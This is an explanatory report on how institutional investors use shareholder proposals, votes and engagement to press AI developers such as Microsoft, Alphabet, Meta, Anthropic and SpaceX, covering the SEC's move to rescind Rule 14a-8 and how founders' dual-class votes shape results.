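# Institutional investors, shareholder proposals and AI risk

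## Who owns the AI companies and how shareholders press them

Institutional investors are organisations that invest large sums for other people, such as pension funds, sovereign funds (which invest a state's savings) and fund managers. They own much of the stock of the listed companies that build advanced AI. A share normally carries a vote at the company's annual meeting, and large holders can usually talk to management too. Some investors have used both to press AI developers over the harm their products might do. These methods come from the older practice of pressing companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters.

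### From a saver's money to a vote

Suppose a teacher pays into a state pension plan. The plan is an asset owner, meaning an institution that owns money or holds it for beneficiaries. Few asset owners pick all their own shares, so the plan gives much of the money to an asset manager, a firm such as BlackRock or Vanguard that invests other people's money for a fee. The manager then buys shares in Microsoft. The teacher, the plan and the manager all have some connection to those shares, but only one of the three can vote them.

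Who votes the shares depends on the form of the investment. If the plan buys into a pooled fund, the fund is the shareholder, and the manager's staff normally vote for everyone in it. If the plan hires the manager to run a separate account, the plan owns the shares itself and the contract specifies who votes; large pension funds often keep that right. Some asset owners manage most of their shares themselves. Norges Bank, the central bank that runs Norway's sovereign fund, votes its own holdings, and MarketBeat (2026) put its Microsoft stake at about $50 billion. The teacher doesn't get a ballot in any of these cases. If the teacher had bought Microsoft shares through a broker, the broker would have sent the teacher a voting form.

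Asset managers and pension funds own shares in thousands of companies and cannot research every ballot item themselves. Many buy research from proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, which examine the items and recommend how to vote.

Microsoft makes a good worked example because it has one class of common stock, with one vote per share. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US regulator, gives 7,425,545,491 shares outstanding on July 23, 2026. The largest institutional holders, according to Investing.com's ownership page, *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)*, are these:

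| Holder | Shares (millions) | Part of the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vanguard | 718 | 9.67% |
| BlackRock | 601 | 8.09% |
| State Street | 306 | 4.12% |
| Capital Research | 222 | 2.99% |
| Geode | 183 | 2.46% |
| FMR (Fidelity) | 176 | 2.37% |
| T. Rowe Price | 136 | 1.84% |

All seven are asset managers, and together they hold just under a third of the company. Mutual funds and exchange-traded funds hold 40% of all shares, other institutions hold 35%, and individuals and other companies hold the remaining quarter. The figures lag a little because managers report their holdings quarterly; Vanguard's count dates from the end of 2025, according to MarketBeat. The table lists shares under the firm that manages them, and Vanguard manages nearly all of its 718 million shares for clients. The table is therefore a better guide to who votes the shares than to who owns them, though it does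 not separate out the clients who keep their votes.

The voting rules increase the asset managers' influence because they exclude unvoted shares from the total. At Microsoft's 2025 meeting, a director needed a majority of the votes cast, which did not include abstentions or shares whose owners had given their broker no instructions (Microsoft, 2025). Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street hold 21.9% of Microsoft's shares. If we assume for illustration that the holders of 80% of all shares voted, those three firms would cast about 27% of the votes.

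The people who write the proposals are a different and much smaller group. An order of Catholic sisters and 55 other shareholders filed a proposal on human rights for Microsoft's annual meeting, which is scheduled for December 8, 2026 (*Annual Meeting*, 2026). *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a supporting statement from Investor Advocates for Social Justice, puts the filers' combined holding at more than $300 million, which is about one ten-thousandth of Microsoft. The same proposal won over 26% of the vote in 2025, when its filers held $80 million. Nearly all of that support came from investors who had no part in drafting it, and any campaign of this sort depends on persuading such investors.

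### Which developers shareholders can reach

Alphabet (the parent of Google and Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have long been publicly traded, so anyone can buy shares, and shareholders who meet certain conditions can put a proposal to the annual meeting. Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares, which give their founders more votes per share than ordinary investors. Campaigners at such companies therefore often quote independent support, the percentage of votes in favour excluding those cast by founders and other insiders.

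Two more AI developers joined the stock market in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had recently merged with his AI developer xAI when it held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in June. *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported that the sale raised $75 billion. The shares began trading on June 12. Musk kept majority control and outside shareholders received limited legal rights, according to *SpaceX (SPAX) IPO Gives Musk Majority Control While Investors Face Losses* (Scott, 2026).

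Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed with its own IPO on November 19. It raised a record $81.3 billion, and its shares opened at $111.50, up from an offer price of $83 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its $1.5 trillion valuation makes it one of the largest listed companies in the world (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the offered shares for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

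Those investors get one vote for each Class A share, but they cannot outvote the founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, a vehicle owned by its seven co-founders has 50.1% of the voting power on matters that go to stockholders generally. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity." Its directors therefore have a stronger legal basis than most for giving up profit for safety, and its outside shareholders have little power to make them do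 so or to stop them.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has taken only a preliminary step toward a stock market listing. On June 8, 2026, it disclosed that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, which the regulator reviews before the public sees it. The announcement came shortly after a similar one from Anthropic (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*). OpenAI had not settled the timing and was still weighing the advantages of staying private (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It had not listed by early December. Until it lists, a pension fund with no stake in OpenAI cannot buy one on an exchange and file a proposal. The fund's most direct route is through Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI.

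### The tools, from mild to severe

The investment industry uses the word engagement for any contact with a company that an investor means to change what the company does or discloses. Beyond talking, shareholders can use votes, courts and the market. In rough order of force, the tools are:

1. In private talks, investors meet executives or directors and ask for a change without making the request public.
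2. In a public letter, they make the request where other shareholders, employees and journalists can read it.
3. With a shareholder proposal, they put a written request to a vote at the annual meeting, though in the United States the result is usually advisory and the board may ignore it even if it passes.
4. By voting against a director, they try to cost a particular person a seat on the board.
5. In a lawsuit, they ask a court to make the company or its directors pay or change course, for which they must show a breach of the law and not just poor judgment.
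6. By selling their shares, they give up their votes and hope that enough others follow to lower the price and make new capital dearer.

Shareholder proposals reach the ballot in the United States through Rule 14a-8, the federal rule that requires companies to print qualifying proposals in their own voting papers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is moving to end federal oversight of such votes, but Microsoft has agreed to preserve its shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

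The ranking is approximate, because a board may well worry more about a call from a manager with a tenth of the stock than about a lawsuit from someone with ten shares. Investors also combine tools. For example, the statement supporting the Microsoft human rights proposal is in effect a public letter asking for votes.

Many of the largest shareholders can't sell their shares, because they are index funds, which promise to hold whatever is in a published list of shares. When SpaceX listed, funds with $5.79 trillion tracking MSCI's indexes had to buy it within ten trading days, whether or not their savers wanted it, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). They could not refuse because of the price, even though the research firm Morningstar valued SpaceX at less than half of what the company was asking. The funds must keep the shares for as long as the index includes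 them, so a manager who dislikes how the company handles AI can only talk to it, vote or sue.

### Restraint, and four kinds of request

Restraint here means a developer's choice to slow, limit or halt building or releasing AI for safety reasons, at some cost to its profit. This excludes delaying a model because it crashes too often, which is ordinary quality control, and cancelling a model nobody would buy, which gives up no profit.

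There are good reasons to expect shareholders to work against restraint. Investors buy AI stocks for growth. On SpaceX's first day of trading, they bid the shares up by more than 19% although the company was losing billions. Arab News' *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire* (2026) attributes the rise to a bet that spending on satellites, orbital data centers and AI would pay off later. A company that announced a pause would disappoint investors who had just made that bet.

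Executive pay pushes the same way without any investor having to ask. In its 2025 proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before they vote, Microsoft explained how it calculated its executives' performance stock awards. Over the three years to June 2025, the executives scored 107.68% of target on business measures. Microsoft then multiplied that score by 1.5 because its shareholders' returns were so high relative to those of other large American companies, which brought the payout to 161.52% of target. In the last of those years, growth in Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft sells much of its AI, made up 35% of the business score, and growth in Microsoft's other cloud revenue made up another 35%. A tenth of chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus depended on security, but none of his measures rewarded holding back an AI system.

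AI companies also need capital. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus, put Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. Revenue may cover much of the difference, but a company with bills of that size has to care how investors would react to a slowdown. Mowshowitz also read the prospectus as a refusal to slow the most advanced development alone. On this reading, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but any other measures would have to apply across the industry, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. This is one critic's interpretation, but it identifies the hardest problem for any shareholder who wants restraint. A company that holds back alone will fall behind, and the shareholder will bear part of the loss.

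Investors might press AI companies for restraint, contrary to what people expect of them. The best reason to think so is that large investors own shares in many companies. A universal owner is an investor so widely diversified that when one company harms others, the investor's own portfolio loses value. Vanguard's clients own shares in Microsoft, but also in the banks, insurers and hospitals that a dangerous AI system might damage. Investors could also help more modestly, by not voting out the directors of a company that chose restraint on its own.

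Any answer has to start from what shareholders have asked for, and "AI proposals" covers requests of very different weight. Four steps separate them:

1. Shareholders ask for a report: the company should study a risk or a policy and publish what it finds.
2. They ask for oversight: the company should change who is responsible for the risk, for instance by giving a board committee the job.
3. They ask for limits on use: the company should refuse certain customers or forbid certain applications of systems it already has.
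4. They ask for limits on development: the company should not build or release a system at all, or not until it has met some safety condition.

A proposal's place on the scale depends on the action it would require, whatever its subject. The human rights proposal at Microsoft concerns military customers, but its filers are requesting a report rather than a limit on use. They want Microsoft to publish an assessment of whether its checks on such customers work, which it could do while keeping every contract. Even a ban on military customers, which would cost significant revenue, might not delay the next model. Shareholders ask for restraint directly only when they request limits on development.

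## How a shareholder proposal reaches the ballot, and the move to end the federal rule

A shareholder request to an AI company, whether for a report or a halt, has little chance unless it appears on the company's voting form. Few shareholders attend an annual meeting. Most vote by proxy, returning the form, called a proxy card, to authorise someone at the company to cast their votes as marked. In the early twentieth century, companies often used cards that gave management broad discretion, and shareholders sometimes signed without knowing everything that would come up at the meeting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026).

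Congress responded in 1934 by giving the SEC power to regulate how companies ask for proxies. The SEC came to believe that a company misleads its shareholders if it asks for their votes without telling them about a proposal it knows one of them will make, so in 1942 it adopted the first version of Rule 14a-8.

### From filing to vote

To file the human rights proposal on Microsoft's December 8 ballot, a shareholder had to have owned at least $2,000 of Microsoft stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Shareholders can't pool their holdings to reach these minimums, so each of the 56 filers had to qualify separately. The proposal and its supporting statement together could not exceed 500 words.

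In the text posted by the Catholic social justice group IPJC (2026), the filers ask the board to "publish a report, at reasonable cost and omitting proprietary information". The report would assess how well Microsoft prevents, identifies and addresses customers' use of its AI and cloud products to violate human rights or the laws of war. The filers "request" the report because state law generally does not let shareholders order a board to act, so nearly all proposals are advisory. The main exception is an amendment to the bylaws, the company's internal rules. The limits on cost and proprietary information preempt two objections the board could raise.

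A company that receives a proposal can print it, negotiate or try to exclude it. Rule 14a-8 gives thirteen grounds for exclusion, and the company has to show that one applies, according to *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, which Lewis, Rothstein and colleagues wrote on behalf of investors who want to keep the rule. For example, a company may exclude a proposal that it has already carried out or one that duplicates another on the same ballot.

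The most important ground for excluding AI proposals is "ordinary business", which the SEC added in 1954 to keep shareholders from running daily operations by vote. The SEC's 1998 guidance split it into two tests. The first lets a company exclude a proposal about routine matters, such as which products the company sells, unless the proposal raises a policy issue significant enough to go beyond daily business. The second lets a company exclude a proposal so detailed that it micromanages the company.

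A proposal might ask a developer not to release a model until it passes a specified safety test. This request concerns a product decision and dictates how management should make it. The filers could reply that catastrophic risk is a significant policy issue, but they would still face the objection that the proposal micromanages the company. A request for a report on the same risk leaves the decision with management and is easier to defend. The ordinary business ground therefore gives filers a reason to ask for reports even when they want restraint.

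Shareholders have voted before on a request that a company stop making a product. In the late 1960s the Medical Committee for Human Rights, a group of doctors and other health workers, asked Dow Chemical to stop making napalm, which American forces were using in Vietnam. SEC staff let Dow leave the proposal off the ballot without saying which ground for exclusion applied, and in 1970 a federal appeals court sent the matter back to the SEC. Dow then put the proposal on the ballot, and fewer than 3% of voting shareholders supported it. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1972 because there was nothing left to decide.

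Until late 2025, SEC staff reviewed disputes over whether a company could leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot. The company sent them its reasons at least 80 days before it filed its voting papers, and the shareholders who had filed the proposal could respond. If the staff agreed with the company, they issued a "no-action letter", stating that they would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. Only a court could make a binding decision, but companies and investors generally followed the letters.

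Many disputes end when the company offers part of what the filers want, such as a disclosure or a new policy, and the filers withdraw the proposal. The company avoids a public vote, and the filers get a commitment from a board that could have ignored the result. About 70% of the proposals that companies received for 2026 went to a vote, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* by Zepralka, Perry and colleagues. Most of the rest were withdrawn or excluded, so voting records alone understate what filers obtain.

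If the proposal survives, the company prints it with the filers' statement and the board's reply. The reply has no word limit and nearly always recommends voting against the proposal. The filers can then campaign for votes. Small shareholders used to do this partly by posting notices on the SEC's public filing system, but in January 2026 SEC staff said they would object to notices from anyone not required to file one. The SEC now wants to abolish the notices for large shareholders too, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026).

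Most proposals that reach a vote lose. Zepralka and colleagues counted 68 that won a majority out of 570 votes in 2025, and 36 out of the 425 votes held in the 2026 season by the time they wrote. No AI proposal has won. Those on 2026 ballots received between 0% and 26% support, with a median of about 10%.

### Why a losing vote can still matter

A proposal that loses can come back if enough shareholders supported it. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject as one voted on within the past three years if the most recent vote fell short of a threshold. The threshold is 5% after one vote in the past five years, 15% after two, and 25% after three or more. Microsoft's human rights proposal received over 26% in 2025, enough to meet the highest threshold. An AI proposal with the median 10% could return after its first vote, but would need 15% on its second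 to return again. Filers who want to keep up pressure for several years therefore need a request that a fair number of large investors will support, and few of those investors are likely to support a halt.

Directors also learn from the result. If a board recommends voting against a proposal and a quarter of the votes support it, the board knows that some of its large shareholders disagree, and those shareholders also vote on whether the directors keep their seats. IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026) makes this point about newer subjects such as AI and data centers, on which boards may not yet know what investors expect. Attanayake's *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (2026) notes that companies can feel pressure from nonbinding votes.

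The best-documented successes concern how companies govern themselves. In *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points against ending the rule, McRitchie (2026) notes that proxy access, which lets long-term shareholders put their own director candidates on the company's ballot, spread from 6 companies to about 800. McRitchie also cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe that links passing a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in the share price beyond what the market would predict. These figures are good evidence that advisory votes can change companies, but they do not carry over easily to AI, because proxy access costs a company almost no revenue and the share price result concerns proposals that passed.

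### How the SEC stopped refereeing

In February 2025 SEC staff withdrew earlier guidance that had favoured filers, which made it easier for companies to exclude proposals as ordinary business. That October the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called for a "fundamental reassessment" of the rule and suggested that companies could exclude all advisory proposals as improper under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. According to the Congressional Research Service, Atkins expressed "high confidence" that the staff would agree if a company supplied a lawyer's opinion supporting that view. No company had tried this when Zepralka and colleagues reviewed the 2026 season.

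Microsoft, meanwhile, had asked the staff in August 2025 to approve the exclusion of a proposal by John Chevedden, a frequent filer, for an independent board chair, saying it had arrived late. The federal government shut down on October 1 before the staff replied, and Microsoft left the proposal out of its voting papers anyway, as Manifest's *Microsoft Shareholder Proposal No Action SEC* recounts. Chevedden then urged shareholders to vote against the chair of the board's governance committee, according to BCLP's *shareholder proposal strategies during government shutdown or post shutdown bottleneck*. Microsoft could not remove that vote from the ballot.

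On November 17, 2025, the SEC staff announced that they would stop ruling on most exclusions for the 2026 season because of the backlog from the shutdown. They would still rule when a company called a proposal improper under state law. A company could also get a "no-objection" letter by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion, which the staff did not examine. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, by Keel, May and colleagues, reports that the staff ended both kinds of reply on August 14, 2026. A company must still file its reasons 80 days ahead and send them to the shareholder who filed the proposal, but the staff no longer respond.

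Companies filed about 191 notices of exclusion in 2026, according to Zepralka and colleagues, down from more than 378 requests in the 2025 season, as Ising, Mueller and colleagues reported in *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*. Companies withdrew 18 of the 191 notices and did not seek a reply to another 15. The staff issued no-objection letters for all of the remaining 158.

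Amazon's record suggests that fewer proposals could reach a vote when SEC staff don't review a company's reasons for excluding them. In 2025, when the staff did review those reasons, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed on five, the filers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, without that review, Amazon tried to exclude seven and none went to a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The pattern comes from one company and a small number of proposals, since Alphabet filed only one notice in each year and Meta filed two in 2025 and none in 2026.

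Submissions across the market fell 17%, from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026. The staff's withdrawal can't explain the whole drop, because some kinds of proposal were already declining. Environmental proposals fell from 182 in 2024 to 138 in 2025, before the staff stepped back, and then to 97 in 2026. AI proposals rose from 12 to 18 to 20 over the same three years. Lewis and colleagues still argue that the change hurt AI proposals in particular, because neither companies nor filers had staff guidance on such a new subject. The numbers support this only weakly. An average of 90% of AI proposals have reached a vote each year since 2024, though that average could hide a lower rate in 2026, and nobody can count the proposals that investors decided not to write.

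Six shareholders sued companies in the 2026 season to get their proposals onto the ballot, and opponents also sued the SEC. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Complaint Challenging Restrictions on Shareholder Proposal Rights* (2026) reports their claim that the no-objection letters had made review a formality.

The threat of lawsuits probably kept many proposals on the ballot. Zepralka and colleagues say it was a major concern for companies, and Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that some companies included proposals they might lawfully have excluded. But the threat protects only filers who can pay for a lawsuit. According to Lewis and colleagues, companies more readily excluded proposals from filers they judged unlikely to sue. A pension fund can hire lawyers, but someone with $2,000 of stock would spend more than that on the first few hours of legal advice.

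### The proposal to rescind the rule

On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to end Rule 14a-8, mainly on legal grounds. Atkins (2026) argues in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* that Congress never authorised the SEC to decide which matters shareholders may vote on, and that this is a question for the state in which a company incorporates.

Defenders of the rule point to the 1934 statute, which lets the SEC regulate proxies "in the public interest or for the protection of investors". A federal appeals court upheld the SEC's authority to issue the rule in 1947. The dispute is largely about whether Rule 14a-8 concerns disclosure, which federal law plainly covers, or shareholders' powers, which belong to the states. It concerns both. Telling shareholders what another shareholder plans to propose is disclosure, but the ownership thresholds do not come from state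 law, and the Congressional Research Service likens the grounds for exclusion to a federal common law. Atkins's argument therefore has some force, but it is stronger against the SEC's practice of deciding which proposals companies may leave out than against the basic duty to print them.

The SEC also gives policy reasons in its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026). It considers the original justifications for the rule unproven or outdated, and says that a federal rule has discouraged states and companies from developing their own rules. Atkins expects states to compete for companies by devising sensible systems. Some investors expect the same competition to produce a "race to bottom", according to *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026). These investors have a point, because a board normally initiates a move to another state, and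 a state that wants more incorporations has reason to offer what boards like.

McRitchie reports that the SEC expects rescinding the rule to save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal, and that it assigns no dollar value to the rule's benefits. As You Sow (2026), an organisation that files proposals for shareholders, says that printing a quarter-page statement costs very little compared with leaving investors' concerns about risk unheard. Companies also pay for the time lawyers and executives spend on each proposal, but $49,000 is trivial for a company of Microsoft's size.

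Critics also object that a few people set the agenda. Ising and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies, say that the ten most active filers accounted for a substantial majority of the more than 802 proposals they counted in 2025, and that many of these proposals have little connection to shareholder value. This is a fair complaint about who writes proposals, but other shareholders can vote the proposals down, and usually do.

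Opposition to rescission extends well beyond frequent filers. More than a dozen state treasurers signed a letter to the SEC opposing its changes, and McRitchie draws on evidence from the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds, endowments and foundations. The Council's members manage about $5 trillion, according to Mahoney's *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026). Lewis and colleagues predict that without the rule, investors would sue more often and vote against more directors and pay packages. Chevedden's response to Microsoft is a small example.

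The public comment period closed on November 20. As of December 1 the SEC had not adopted the change, so the rule remained in force, although the SEC no longer refereed disputes under it. McRitchie thought a final vote could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings. Lawyers told Webb and Gambetta that a court challenge could pause a repeal. Filing deadlines for spring meetings generally fall months earlier, so the SEC could end the rule after investors have submitted their 2027 proposals. McRitchie wants the current rule to govern any proposals already submitted.

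### What would be left

Shareholders could still make proposals if the federal rule were rescinded, but companies could leave them out of their voting papers unless state law or their own bylaws required otherwise. No American state now requires companies to print them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all went public as Delaware corporations. Delaware lets shareholders raise "proper" business at a meeting, but its courts have not settled whether an advisory request counts. The leading case, from 2008, concerned a binding bylaw that would have made a company repay the costs of certain campaigns to elect directors. Delaware's Supreme Court held that the bylaw was a proper subject for a shareholder vote but would be unlawful if adopted, because it could stop directors from carrying out their duties.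 A binding rule against releasing a certain kind of AI model could be unlawful for the same reason. Ising and colleagues think Delaware could decide that advisory proposals are improper, in which case shareholders would depend on whatever each company chose to offer. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, so Delaware's rulings would not bind the courts that interpret its shareholders' rights. Washington State has no printing requirement to replace the federal one.

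Since 2025, Texas has let eligible companies make shareholder proposals harder to bring. These companies can require filers to hold $1 million of voting shares, or 3% of the voting stock, for at least six months, and to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. The $1 million threshold is 500 times the lowest federal one. A coalition like Microsoft's, with more than $300 million of stock, could meet the ownership test, but soliciting so many holders would be expensive. Microsoft's seven largest institutional holders own just under a third of its shares, so at a company with similar ownership the filers would have to reach many smaller holders too. These rules could matter for AI developers because SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

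Companies could adopt bylaws that set their own rules for printing proposals. Ising and colleagues suggest that such rules might set high ownership requirements, limit how many shareholders can combine their stakes and cap the number of proposals on a ballot. McRitchie warns that boards can often change bylaws without asking shareholders.

A shareholder can already skip the company's ballot and make a proposal "from the floor" of the meeting, but this is expensive. The shareholder needs to send a separate proxy card to enough investors to have a chance of winning, because otherwise management may use the proxies it holds to vote against the proposal. In 2024 the AFL-CIO and the United Mine Workers sent cards to the owners of at least half the stock of Warrior Met Coal. The company then had to list the unions' five proposals on its own card to vote its proxies on them.

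The SEC's plan would take away much of that leverage. A company could leave a floor proposal off its card and still vote its proxies against it if it described the proposal, said how it meant to vote and gave shareholders a box to tick if they objected. Under the SEC's preferred version, management could vote the proxy of any shareholder who left the box blank. The SEC's full release, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), lists the opposite default as an alternative.

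Suppose that investors hold 100 shares and the owners of 26 support a proposal. If the company prints the proposal on its card and everyone votes, the result is 26 for and 74 against. If the company leaves it off and everyone returns the company's card, supporters can only tick the box that stops management from voting their shares, so the result is none for and 74 against. To vote in favour, they would have to use the filer's card, which the filer would have to pay to send them.

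These changes would affect small shareholders far more than large ones. BlackRock can ask to speak to Microsoft's executives whether or not Rule 14a-8 exists, but a religious order with a small holding relies on the rule to put its proposal before BlackRock and every other voting shareholder.

Shareholders can also bargain for access, but only one company at a time. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group that has filed proposals on AI training data at Alphabet and Meta, got Microsoft to promise to keep shareholders' proposal rights through 2027. Holloway reported the promise a week after the SEC published its plan. Microsoft holds its annual meeting in December, so the promise should cover one more ballot after this year's.

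## How founders' extra votes change the result

At Alphabet and Meta, a shareholder proposal can pass only if the founders allow it, because their dual-class shares give them a majority of the votes. For the 2026 annual meetings, Glass Lewis put the founders' voting power at 52.9% for Alphabet and 60.8% for Meta, though they own less than 20% of either company's economic value.

Alphabet actually has three classes. Anyone can buy Class A or Class C on the stock market, but Class C has no vote. Insiders hold nearly all of Class B, which has ten votes per share. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the ballot results, gives these figures for April 6, 2026, the date that determined who could vote:

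| Class | Votes per share | Part of all shares | Part of all votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| B | 10 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| C | 0 | 45.0% | 0% |

When a holder sells a Class B share, it becomes a Class A share with one vote, so the founders would lose control if they sold enough. Stock issued to employees doesn't weaken that control, because Alphabet pays them in Class C shares, which carry no votes.

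Alphabet (2026) reported in its proxy statement that Larry Page had 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%. Their total of 52.7% is slightly below Glass Lewis's figure. A shareholder proposal needs a majority of the votes that are present at the meeting and eligible to count on that item. If Page and Brin voted against a proposal and every other shareholder voted for it, it would get 47.3%. Neither founder has a majority alone, so if they split, the other shareholders would decide. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can defeat any proposal by himself.

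### Taking the founders out of the count

A reported result of 12% at Alphabet therefore says little about what ordinary investors think. The formula for independent support corrects for this:

independent support = votes in favour ÷ (all votes cast − insiders' votes)

The formula assumes that the insiders voted all their shares against the proposal. Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, so outsiders have to rely on that assumption. It is fairly safe for Page and Brin, who both sit on the board that recommended voting against all ten shareholder proposals in 2026.

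One of those ten, from the National Legal and Policy Center, asked for a report on the data Alphabet uses to train AI. Glass Lewis reported 12.3% support. Turnout was 91.3% of all votes, so the founders, who held 52.7%, cast about 58% of the votes at the meeting, and everyone else cast about 42%. Dividing 12.3 by 42 gives independent support of about 29%.

Support among the other shareholders was a little higher when calculated from the exact vote counts. The turnout figure includes 580 million "broker non-votes", which belong to shareholders who gave their brokers no instructions. Brokers may vote those shares on routine items such as the choice of auditor, so the shares count as present, but Alphabet excludes them when it counts votes on a shareholder proposal. That leaves 12.37 billion votes on the training data proposal. The founders had 7.48 billion of these, and the proposal got 1.51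 billion of the remaining 4.89 billion, or 31%.

The correction changes how the companies compare. Amazon has one vote per share, and 18.4% of its votes in 2026 supported a proposal about whether data centers and AI would stop it meeting its climate targets. Similar proposals got only 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta. Without the founders' votes, Alphabet's result becomes about 18.5%. Meta's becomes at least 17.6%, because Zuckerberg's share of the votes cast can't be smaller than his share of all votes. Investors at the three companies apparently held much the same view, and nearly all of the difference came from the share structure. (Amazon's figure still includes the votes of its own insiders, so it is a little low by this measure.)

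Microsoft also has one vote per share. Counting only independent votes, Alphabet's training data proposal did slightly better than Microsoft's 2025 human rights proposal, even though Microsoft's 26% of the total vote was about twice Alphabet's share.

The founders' votes can also stop a proposal from coming back, because Rule 14a-8's resubmission thresholds apply to the total vote, including the founders' votes. A proposal that has been voted on twice needs 15% to return, and the training data proposal got about 12% at Alphabet in both 2025 and 2026. If the rule survives, Alphabet may exclude the proposal in 2027, although it won nearly a third of independent votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* lists the proposal as able to return, but does not account for the 15% threshold.

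Founder control hides how many other investors support these proposals, but no AI proposal would have passed under any version of the calculation. Without any Class B votes, the training data proposal would have received an estimated 38% of the vote, and a proposal to write AI oversight into the charter of the board's audit committee would have received 12%.

### One share, one vote

Founders' extra votes do change the result on proposals to end founder control. In 2026 Mercy Investment Services and a NorthStar Asset Management pension plan asked Alphabet's board to move to one vote per share within seven years, or another period the board could justify. They argued that Page and Brin kept control despite no longer leading the company, and that insiders' votes had made it possible to create non-voting Class C shares over other shareholders' opposition. The board answered that the existing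 structure gives Alphabet strategic flexibility.

The equal-voting proposal at Alphabet got 31.2% of the vote. Support has barely changed in three years. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) records 3.94 billion votes for equal voting and 8.87 billion against, or about 31% in favor. A similar proposal at Meta got 26.5% of all votes in 2026, which represented at least two thirds of the independent vote.

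For Alphabet, the quick method based on turnout gives independent support of about 74%, while *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates 96%. Most of that gap depends on whose votes the analyst removes. The published vote counts and the holdings in Alphabet's proxy statement give the following results, with the board's own proposal on executive pay for comparison:

| Votes removed | Equal voting | Training data report | Executive pay |
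| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31% | 12% | 81% |
| Page and Brin | 79% | 31% | 51% |
| All directors and executive officers | 82% | 32% | 49% |
| All Class B shares | 96% | 38% | 41% |

The 79% figure depends on an assumption about only two people, and the vote counts partly confirm it. Page had 3.89 billion votes and the proposal received 3.85 billion votes in favour, so Page can't have cast all of his for it.

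The estimate of 96% support among Class A shareholders is best read as the top of a range. Directors and executive officers own 92% of Class B, and other holders have about 65 million shares carrying 654 million votes. The estimate assumes that those other holders all voted with the board. If none of them voted, support among Class A shareholders was about 82%, and if they all voted for equal voting, it was about 80%.

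The choice hardly matters for equal voting, which a large majority of outside investors supported on any of these assumptions. It matters a good deal for pay. According to the analysis, most outside investors opposed Alphabet's pay programme, but removing only the founders' votes leaves a slim majority in favour. On the analysis's own assumptions, and with Class C still non-voting, the pay programme would have passed with about 51% under one share, one vote. The analysis's conclusion that it would have failed doesn't follow, because insiders would still have had one vote for each Class B share.

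### Control at SpaceX and Anthropic

Musk controls SpaceX more tightly than Page and Brin control Alphabet. He had 85.1% of the votes before the offering, according to the Council of Institutional Investors' letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class B shares with ten votes each, whose holders also elect a majority of the board as a separate group. That right lasts as long as a single Class B share exists, so Musk could sell most of his stake and still elect most of the board, provided he held most of the remaining Class B stock.

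SpaceX also planned bylaws based on the Texas law that makes filers solicit the holders of 67% of the voting power. Musk has a majority of the votes, so nobody can meet that requirement without soliciting him. The planned bylaws would also make lawsuits harder by sending shareholders' claims to a Texas business court or to arbitration and ruling out class actions.

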